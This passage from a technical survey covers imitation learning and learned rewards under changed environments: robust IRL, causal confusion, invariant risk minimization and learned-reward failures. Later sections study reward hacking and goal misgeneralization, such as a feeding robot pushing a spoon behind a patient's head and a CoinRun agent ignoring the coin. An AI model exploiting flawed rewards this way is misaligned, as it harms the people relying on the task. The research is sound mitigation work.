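An example from the paper shows where the loss comes from. One button leads to a room that gives 1 point per step forever, and another leads to a room that takes away 1 point per step forever. The demonstrator always presses the good button, but one time in ten it fails and sends her to the bad room. The learner's good button never fails. To match how often she visits each room, the learner has to press the bad button in a tenth of its runs. At a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 1.8 of the 9 points it could have earned. The bound allows a loss of 18, which is the difference between the best and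 worst policies, so it gives no useful guarantee here.

Viano and colleagues train the learner with an opponent that, with a fixed probability, takes control and makes the worst available move. If that probability is 10%, the opponent causes the visits to the bad room, so the learner can match the demonstrator while always pressing the good button itself. When the learner then acts without the opponent, its loss is zero.

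In small grid worlds, the demonstrator's moves ended in a random cell up to 20% of the time. Ordinary IRL got worse as this rate moved further from the learner's, while the robust version stayed closer to the best possible policy. However, the robust version's performance depends on the opponent's strength. The main comparison used the best of four strengths, and an opponent that is too strong makes the learner overcautious. The general bound for the robust method is also looser than the one for ordinary IRL, so the evidence for it comes from examples and experiments.

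### Translating between different states and actions

The methods above mostly assume that the demonstrator and learner describe the world in the same terms. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, instead learn two maps between them. The first converts the learner's state into the corresponding state of the demonstrator. A copied policy then gives the action the demonstrator would take there, and the second map converts that action into one of the learner's. For the carts, the first map would leave the state unchanged and the second would double the force.

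GAMA learns maps between the demonstrator's body and the learner's from tasks that both have already demonstrated, without needing to know which moments correspond. It trains the maps to make translated movements look like the demonstrator's to a classifier and to make the translated policy reproduce the learner's own demonstrations. The learner can then attempt a new task without practice. Between a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, GAMA's state map had an average error of 0.18, compared with 1.62 for the best alternative, though this measures the map's accuracy rather than success at a task. A map cannot help if the task needs a joint that the learner lacks.

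A map can also fit all the data and still be wrong. If the shared tasks only involve reaching straight ahead, a map that swaps left and right may fit them perfectly, but a demonstration of reaching left would then make the learner reach right. Kim and colleagues note that more shared tasks leave fewer maps that fit. In this example, one sideways reach would be enough to rule out the wrong map.

Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, do without shared tasks. Their method, GWIL, compares distances within the demonstrator's run with distances within the learner's:

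$$\min_{u} \sum_{x,x',y,y'} \left| d_D(x,x') - d_L(y,y') \right|^2 u_{xy}\, u_{x'y'}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are state-action pairs from the demonstrator's run, $y$ and $y'$ are pairs from the learner's, and $u_{xy}$ is the amount of $x$ matched to $y$. The learner never has to compare its body directly with the demonstrator's. It receives a higher score for runs whose internal shape is similar to that of the demonstrator's run, and reinforcement learning maximizes that score.

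The method cannot distinguish a path from its mirror image, because both have the same internal distances. If the demonstrator walks four cells east to a goal, a learner that walks four cells west can get a perfect score while moving away from it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy only up to such transformations. They suggest training from several random starting points, but somebody then has to recognize which result does the task. Another survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points to a method that uses a few known matches between the two bodies. Matching the two goal positions would rule out the walk west.

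### Imitation methods that optimize a score

Several of these methods have "imitation" in their names but work much like IRL in the new environment.

| Method | Score it optimizes | Where it practices |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL, I2L, DYNAIL | Learned from the demonstrations | The learner's environment |
| Robust IRL | An inferred reward | The learner's environment, with an opponent |
| GWIL | Calculated from distances | The learner's environment |
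| RIME | Learned from several experts | Sampled environments, not the final one |
| GAMA | None | Nowhere, but it needs demonstrations by both bodies |

SAIL's score, like GAIL's, is used for training and is not a reward to keep for another environment. But SAIL's policy for the ant with shorter legs had both a score and time to practice, so its success is weak evidence that copied behavior transfers without further training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, SAIL did better than both GAMA and cloning demonstrations from the learner's own body. Only SAIL could practice in the learner's simulator, which suggests how much practice can matter.

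## Imitation based on causes that hold across environments

Practicing in the new environment can fix a copied policy, but it is often impossible or dangerous. Sometimes the policy fails because it responds to the wrong part of its input, and then there is an easier fix.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images showing the dashboard and the view through the windshield, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. Once that network is driving, only its own braking can turn on the light, so it doesn't start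 to brake.

The light is a *spurious cue*, meaning that it accompanies the right action without causing it. To test the effect of such cues, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Clones given this input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as clones without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that saw the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out demonstrations *better* than the clone that didn't, but it scored lower when it played. The usual check on a clone, accuracy on held-out demonstrations, therefore ranked the worse policy higher.

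De Haan and colleagues cite driving-simulator results from Wang and colleagues that show the same pattern. A policy that was also given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, since the previous action is the spurious cue.

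One way to find the true causes is to experiment. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets and kept the one that earned the highest total score. On two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs. But it requires a score for each run, which is close to the reward that copying is meant to avoid needing. They also tried asking the expert what to do in states where different subsets led to different actions, which worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. GAIL was unaffected by the extra input on the one task where they could compare, probably because it learns from the results of its own actions, but it took about 1,500 runs. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither a reward nor further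 help from the expert, but somebody must be able to choose the state in which each run starts.

### Finding the cue that stays the same

If experiments are impossible, demonstrations from several environments can help separate causes from spurious cues. The idea is to keep only the features whose relation to the expert's action is the same in every environment. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into an objective for supervised learning, known as IRM:

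$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

Here $\Phi$ computes features from the input, $w$ turns the features into a prediction, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The condition allows only features for which the same $w$ is best in every environment. Without it, the formula would describe ordinary learning on pooled data.

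The simplest example in the paper is abstract, but it can describe a driver on winding roads. Let $X_1$ be the bend in the road, $Y$ the driver's steering and $X_2$ a dashboard display of the steering angle:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{the driver's deviations}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{display error}$$

The bends and the driver's deviations each have a variance of 10 on the first road and 20 on the second. The display error has a variance of 1 on both roads.

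| Inputs | Best rule, first road | Best rule, second road | Mean squared error on the two roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 1.00 × bend | 1.00 × bend | 10 and 20 |
| Display | 0.95 × display | 0.98 × display | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 × bend + 0.91 × display | 0.05 × bend + 0.95 × display | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the rule that uses the bend is the same on both roads, so IRM chooses it, although its error on the demonstrations is more than ten times as large. (Never steering would also satisfy the condition, but with an even larger error.)

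A clone trained on the pooled demonstrations sets its steering to one sixteenth of the bend plus fifteen sixteenths of the display. When the clone drives, the display shows its own last action. If the car enters a bend with its wheels straight, the display reads zero, and the clone at first turns the wheel only a sixteenth as far as it should. Even with a perfectly accurate display, it needs 11 steps to turn the wheel halfway to the correct angle.

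The exact condition is hard to enforce in a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

Now $\Phi$ makes the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is positive if scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in any one environment. The pooled clone is penalized because it would do slightly better on the first road if it steered less and on the second if it steered more, while the rule that follows the bend has no penalty.

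Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on colored images of digits. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. The color matched it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. A network trained on the pooled data classified 17.1% of the test images correctly, and one trained with the penalty classified 66.9% correctly. The best possible score without using color was 75%.

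### Copying only the causes

Demonstrations add a difficulty that labeled images lack, because each action affects what the learner sees next. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, designed a method for this case, ICIL, that learns entirely from recordings. It assumes that every observation combines a shared part $s$, which determines the expert's action, with a noise part that differs between environments. Neural networks learn to separate the two, and training combines five goals:

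1. A classifier tries to tell from $s$ which environment an observation came from, and the network that computes $s$ learns to make it fail.
2. The two parts together must predict the next observation, so that $s$ can't discard too much.
3. The two parts must share as little information as possible.
4. The policy must predict the expert's action from $s$ alone.
5. The policy's actions should lead to observations like the expert's. A separate model scores this, using the next observation that the networks predict.

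Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three control tasks with three spurious inputs, each a copy of a real one. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by random numbers between −1 and 1 in the test. In a fourth task, an Atari game, they tilted the picture 10 degrees to the left or right during training and showed it upright in the test. ICIL consistently scored higher than cloning and three other offline methods. Adding the IRM penalty to those methods generally didn't help and made their training less stable. On a pole-balancing task, removing the first of ICIL's five goals hurt performance more than removing any other one.

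Another experiment used intensive care records to predict when doctors put patients on a ventilator. It added 20 variables that matched the doctor's decision 10% or 20% of the time in training and 80% of the time in the test. ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for cloning and 79.4% for the best alternative. These figures don't measure whether patients did better.

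These results are good, but the researchers planted the spurious cues, and it is less clear how well ICIL would find ones that nobody had planted. ICIL also assumes that $s$ responds to actions in the same way in every environment, so it could help a robot in the maze cope with fresh paint but has no guarantee for a slick floor.

### The same idea for rewards

Inferred rewards can also absorb spurious cues, as can rewards learned from people's preferences. Suppose several experts cross a field to the same gate, and most of them like to walk along the north edge. IRL on the pooled demonstrations may conclude that the north edge is valuable in itself. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, therefore treat each group of experts as a separate environment. In maximum-entropy IRL, their version of the IRM penalty for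 a group $e$ is

$$\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi] \,\right\rVert^2$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the learned features, averaged first over the group's demonstrations and then over the paths that the inferred reward predicts. No single prediction about the north edge can match both the experts who use it and those who avoid it. Progress toward the gate can match everyone, so the penalty favors features of that kind. In a grid where five groups crossed from left to right by different routes, ordinary IRL overfitted to the routes, whereas the penalized reward increased toward the right.

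Ovinnikov and colleagues then changed the body masses of simulated robots and trained new policies on the inferred rewards. On a two-legged walker, policies trained on AIRL's reward scored −3 without a penalty and 4,163 with the invariance penalty. But a standard penalty that only keeps the reward smooth reached 3,388, and on a one-legged hopper it did slightly better than the invariance penalty (3,383 to 3,335). Much of the improvement may therefore come from restraining the reward network, whether or not the penalty enforces invariance. The demonstrations differed because of random noise in the experts' actions, not because the experts had different preferences, so this is a weak test of the idea. The comparison also did not include copied policies.

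### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examined when IRM finds the stable features, given unlimited data from each environment. In their linear model, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features. The steering example just meets this requirement, with two roads and one display. With fewer environments, the solution with the lowest training error always uses unstable features. A rule that uses only unstable features can even satisfy IRM's condition and have a lower error than the correct rule. A camera image could have dozens of unstable features, such as shadows, weather and road markings, and IRM would then need dozens of environments.

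The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on inputs like those in training but relies on them on all other inputs. It incurs almost no penalty, yet it is nearly always wrong in a sufficiently different environment where the unstable features are correlated with the opposite answer. They prove that such a predictor exists but not that training would find it, and the method worked with two training environments in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments. However, if the training environments were varied enough to rule this predictor out, ordinary learning on pooled data would probably do just as well.

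Adding environments doesn't help either if the cart's weight stays the same. Demonstrations of braking the light cart on a hundred differently painted tracks would all show the same force, which would still be wrong for the heavy cart. Arjovsky and colleagues' theory explicitly excludes changes like the one from the light cart to the heavy cart, because it assumes that the average target, given its causes, is the same in every environment. For an imitator, the target is the expert's action, and a good expert acts differently when the dynamics change. The clone would again need the cart's weight as an input, and demonstrations with carts of different weights.

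### What a robust policy has to contain

A policy that handled every weight, slope and floor would need to reflect how all of these affect the outcome. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this claim. Any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to the variables in its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model* of that environment. Such a model records which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it can predict the effect of changing one of them. If the agent is only slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors are at most proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any known goal.

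The proof recovers the model by watching when the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between the maze's corridors. The short one takes four moves when dry and eight on average when slick, and the long one takes six, so the short one is better if the chance of a slick floor is below one half. An observer who doesn't know that chance tells the robot that somebody will wet the floor on a fraction $q$ of days, and gradually raises $q$. If the robot switches corridors at $q = 0.375$, its policy must reflect a natural chance $p$ of a slick floor such that

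$$0.375 + 0.625\,p = 0.5$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. Similar tests with the weather would reveal whether rain makes the floor slick.

This narrows the gap between copying and inferring a reward. A policy that works under every change contains the same causal information that a planner would need to optimize the reward. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that copying demonstrations will produce such a policy. Richens and Everitt also assume that the goal is known, and their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes a robot that moves through a maze step by step. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites follow-up work that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

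An observer who sees the agent in only one environment learns much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B, and correctly predicts the effects of both on its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that two in five of the original patients already had. Two causal models fit everything observed so far but disagree about the new patients:

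| | A works for | B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Bellot and colleagues calculate how far the AI's preference could go in either direction. In this example, its expected advantage for B over A is at least

$$P_B(\text{same pressure, works}) + P_A(\text{same pressure, fails}) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

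A positive number would mean the AI would certainly not choose A. The corresponding figure for A over B is −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Neither probability in the sum can exceed the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so the observer can make a firm prediction only if more than half of the patients had it.

The AI's goal is the same under both models, so knowing its reward isn't enough to predict which treatment it will choose. If the first model is true but the AI has learned the second, it will have the right goal, helping as many patients as possible, but will give them treatment A, which works for one in five patients, when the alternative works for four in five.

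## What goes wrong when learned rewards are optimized in new environments

The AI in the treatment example had the right goal but the wrong causal model. A robot can also have an accurate model of its surroundings but a reward that is partly wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that improving the model could then do harm, because the robot would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

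### One wrong state in a hundred

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building of 100 cells. The true reward is one point for every step the robot spends at the loading dock and zero elsewhere. The learned reward is right in 99 cells but gives two points per step in the other, a storage closet. A locked door kept everyone out of the closet during the demonstrations, so the data contain no evidence to correct this error.

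While the door stays locked, the robot goes to the dock. Then somebody unlocks it. The dock is five moves away and the closet eight, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the learned reward gives

$$V(\text{dock}) = \frac{0.9^5 \times 1}{1-0.9} = 5.90, \qquad V(\text{closet}) = \frac{0.9^8 \times 2}{1-0.9} = 8.61$$

The robot goes to the closet and stays there. Its true score is zero.

If the learner had scored the closet at minus two points instead, the robot would have avoided it and lost nothing. Optimization favors states whose rewards are overestimated, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of reachable states. Suppose the errors in unvisited cells are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 10 such errors averages 0.77 points, and the largest of 1,000 averages 1.62. At the closet's distance, anything above 1.37 points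 is enough to draw the robot away from the dock.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a reward called "Mirage" for a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward except near a single spot, which it scored above the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

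A low average error on the data may not rule out this danger. If the closet made up one step in 10,000 of the data, overrating it by two points would add only 0.0002 to the average error. But if it made up one step in 100, an average error of 0.001 would limit the overestimate to 0.1 points, and the robot would still go to the dock. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a sufficiently low error on a given data distribution guarantees a low loss after optimization. But it also proves that for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error leads to a bad policy.

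*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related lower bound for learning from a fixed dataset. For any learning method, there is a true reward under which the loss is at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available approximation to the reward and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover what a policy might do. Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks a second term in the bound but not this one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a simpler kind of optimization, which draws $N$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Its bound on the loss grows with the reward's largest error.

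### Training a second policy on the same reward

This kind of failure can happen even without a new environment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward and a policy together. In each round, the policy acted, a simulated judge picked the better of two short clips, the learner adjusted the reward to fit those choices, and the policy trained on the result. The researchers then froze the reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment.

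On the half-cheetah running task, they learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new policies on each reward. Training the original policy for longer, up to eight million steps instead of one million, raised its own score but lowered the scores of the new policies. This is probably because the judge mostly saw clips of good running, which made the reward a poor guide for a policy that had just started training. Luo and colleagues' GAIL classifiers had a similar problem with clumsy behavior.

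The mechanism was easier to see in a grid with two rooms. The original policy mostly stayed in the inner room, where the true reward was, and the learned reward sometimes gave the outer room scores that were too high. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed these failures. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging would reduce a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.22, and the expected largest of 1,000 averaged errors would be only 0.72. But averaging can't remove an error that all five networks learn from the same data.

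These rewards came from comparisons, but Gleave and colleagues found the same pattern in rewards learned from demonstrations. They trained AIRL in the maze, then trained new policies on the rewards it learned, both in the original maze and with the wall moved.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
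| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL with actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons transferred well, so retraining on a learned reward doesn't always fail. The state-only result conflicts with the 2017 experiments, in which state-only AIRL consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. AIRL's success there may depend on details of training.

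*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the retraining test on flawed rewards after correcting them with feedback. The repaired rewards mostly continued to work. But in a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps, but that is hard to do if the new environment requires more training.

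### The spoon behind the head

Spurious cues can cause a more systematic error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They checked the rewards on unseen comparisons and then used the rewards to train policies.

| Task | Unseen comparisons judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
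|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward depended on the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. With made-up scores of one point per centimeter, a spoon 10 centimeters in front of the mouth gets −10 and a spoon at the mouth gets 0, which is the right order. But a spoon 20 centimeters past the mouth gets +20. Optimizing this reward moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

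The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy 277 points and a policy trained on the true reward 124, so poor training of the policy doesn't explain the result. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors in learned rewards "reward confusion", the counterpart of the causal confusion that affects cloned policies.

Missing information made the problem worse. When the reward network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell from 97.3% to 4%. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. Larger reward networks didn't reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward better on the training data but worse on the states that the optimized policy reached.

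In a preliminary test, adding new comparisons as the policy trained did not solve the problem. On the half-cheetah, where reward depends mainly on forward speed, larger datasets did produce rewards roughly in line with the true one. A wrong reward can also be harmless. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a grid world where an extra goal block distorted the learned scores, but the resulting policy was still good.

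### Treating a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should not take even a reward written by its designer literally. The designer chose it with certain environments in mind, so it is mainly evidence about what she wants *there*. If her true weights are $w^*$, the probability that she writes down the weights $\tilde{w}$ for a training environment $\tilde{M}$ is

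$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path the robot takes when it optimizes $\tilde{w}$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the path's features, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each possible true reward is, given the written one.

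In their main example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, without considering lava. Lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 all produce the same behavior on lava-free ground, so the robot cannot tell from her reward which weight she would want. Suppose the robot must later choose between a four-move route through one lava cell and a six-move detour, losing one point per move. If the lava weight is −10, the worst case, the short route scores −14 and the detour −6, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

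Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps with 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when each cell provided only 50 raw measurements and no label for lava. Performance was much worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrain types, which could misclassify lava as the target.

The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar cell held gold worth 10 points, the short route would score +6, but the robot would still take the detour and score −6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Their method also requires the candidate rewards to include the true reward or something close to it.

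One of their approximations treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out the best behavior for that reward in the training environment, then runs IRL on that behavior. On this view, the robot learns no more about lava from a reward written for lava-free ground than from a demonstration of the task there.

### Penalties for leaving the data

A learner can also penalize a policy for departing from familiar behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a reference policy, such as a copied one, and a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is $r$ on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

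Rescale both rewards to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference policy. The new policy's average true reward per step is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left[\bar{R}_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in the closet and the new one spends half, dividing the rest as before. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy score has to rise by about three standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. If the reference policy never enters the closet, the penalty is infinite.

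Many methods penalize unusual *actions* instead. This can fail to deter a visit to the closet, because a single unusual turn is enough to reach it. In *Correlated Proxies*, penalizing unusual state-action visits improved true reward in every test environment, while the penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them.

Tien and colleagues had less success with a classifier trained in advance to recognize unfamiliar states. They subtracted its estimate from the reward, but the policy also exploited the classifier's errors and performed even worse. Penalties have another drawback for transfer. The disabled ant succeeded by crawling in a way that appeared in no demonstration, and a strong penalty for unfamiliar behavior would have discouraged that crawling.

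Another option is to stop optimizing early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that optimizing a proxy commonly raises the true reward at first and then lowers it. If the learner knows a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, it can calculate a safe stopping point. But the method stops as soon as any true reward within that limit would start to fall, even if most would still be rising.

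### Comparing rewards before optimizing them

Testing a trained policy can miss errors in the learned reward that matter once the environment changes. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user likes state A best, then B, then C. The learned reward also ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A and passes every test. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

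Their EPIC distance compares the rewards themselves. It first removes potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a randomly drawn action and next state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

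A small distance from the true reward limits the loss under any dynamics, as long as the comparison covers the transitions that the optimized policies make. Mirage's distance depended heavily on which transitions were compared. It was only 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behavior, which sometimes reached the misleading spot.

EPIC's random draws include impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, and a learned reward's scores for such moves are mostly noise. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that draws next states from a model of the environment. On a simulated arm, DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC did. Policies trained on a reward fitted to labels scored 82.3, and those trained on a reward learned from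 comparisons scored 32.8. Under EPIC, the reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward than the one fitted to labels (0.165 against 0.182), while under DARD it was further away (0.064 against 0.050).

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. If its model of the building has the closet locked, it would never score the move that causes the trouble. A check for transfer therefore needs a model of the *new* environment and test transitions that include those that have become possible there. *STARC* (2023) proves that distances like EPIC can't guarantee a low loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, because scores for moves that never happen can dominate the comparison.

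EPIC and DARD also need a true reward to compare against, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead checks whether a learned reward ranks whole trajectories as the true one does, partly because training policies would take too much computation. The reliability of this check depends on the trajectories used. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards ranked at least 92% of pairs correctly and still failed.

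### A correct reward and a frozen policy

A policy trained on the right reward can still pursue the wrong goal when the environment changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they froze the policy and moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

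This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent remains capable but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Scoring the failed behavior with the training reward distinguishes goal misgeneralization from reward confusion. An agent that misses the coin scores zero, whereas under reward confusion the bad feeding policy scored higher than good feeding.

The coin reward was still correct in the new levels, but the policy was frozen and no longer learned from it. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A good reward therefore transfers only if somebody optimizes it again or if the original training was varied enough.

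Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it does little to correct a mistake that matters in only one level out of 1,000. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the policy to minimize its largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. It proves that a policy that nearly achieves this objective cannot misgeneralize in this way, while one that nearly maximizes the average can. In grid worlds, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find such a policy.

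### How copies and optimizers fail

When a cloned policy fails, it tends to repeat old actions in the wrong place, like the driving network that waited for the brake light. Optimizing a flawed learned reward can instead produce behavior that nobody demonstrated, like moving a spoon behind someone's head. The closest direct evidence for this contrast is Gleave and colleagues' AIRL test, in which the policies trained to imitate the demonstrator did well in the original maze, but new policies optimized for the rewards from the same training runs did badly there. The glucose-monitoring result also fits, since extra optimization made the outcome worse and a frozen clone does none.

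The contrast is only a tendency. The CoinRun agent was frozen but ran competently to the wrong place, and a clone would presumably do the same. Tien and colleagues did not test clones, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the same misleading cue would have done less harm to a copied policy.

Pursuing an error in the learned reward is sometimes no worse than repeating an old action. If the loading dock moves, a clone waiting at the old dock gets no reward, just like the robot in the closet. The difference matters more when some states, such as lava, are far worse than doing nothing. An optimizer that overrates lava will go out of its way to reach it, while a clone will walk into it only if its old actions happen to lead there.

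## Combining learned rewards to solve new tasks

Suppose an office robot has learned two rewards from demonstrations. One gives 10 points for reaching the coffee machine, and the other subtracts one point for every step onto a new carpet. Nobody has shown the robot how to fetch coffee without crossing the carpet, but it can add the two rewards and plan to maximize the sum.

Copied policies don't combine as easily as rewards. From the robot's desk, the direct route to the coffee machine crosses three carpet cells. The "fetch coffee" policy takes that route, while the "avoid the carpet" policy stays at the desk. If the robot picks one of the two at random before each move, it soon ends up on the first carpet cell, where one policy moves it forward and the other moves it back. On average it takes at least four steps on the carpet, more than the three it would take by following the "fetch coffee"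 policy alone. Some robot policies can recombine copied skills when given a new instruction, but that ability has to come from their training.

When inferred rewards are added together, potential shaping does no harm as long as the dynamics stay the same, because the sum of two shaped rewards is a shaped version of the true sum. Differences in scale are a bigger problem. Under the action-by-action model, a demonstrator who takes the better of two routes 88 times in 100 appears to gain two points from it, and one who takes it 99 times appears to gain 4.6. The second demonstrator may be more careful rather than value the route more. If the robot learned about coffee from the careless demonstrator and about carpets from the careful one, it could overrate the carpet relative to the coffee by a factor of 2.3.

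### Successor features

Planning from scratch for every new sum can be slow, but the robot can do much of the calculation in advance. The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, who described each state by the states that tend to follow it. For a fixed policy, let $M(s,s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ after starting in $s$. The policy's value is then

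$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

$M$ depends on the policy and the dynamics, while $R$ depends only on the task. So when the task changes, the robot can calculate its old policy's value on the new task without running the policy again.

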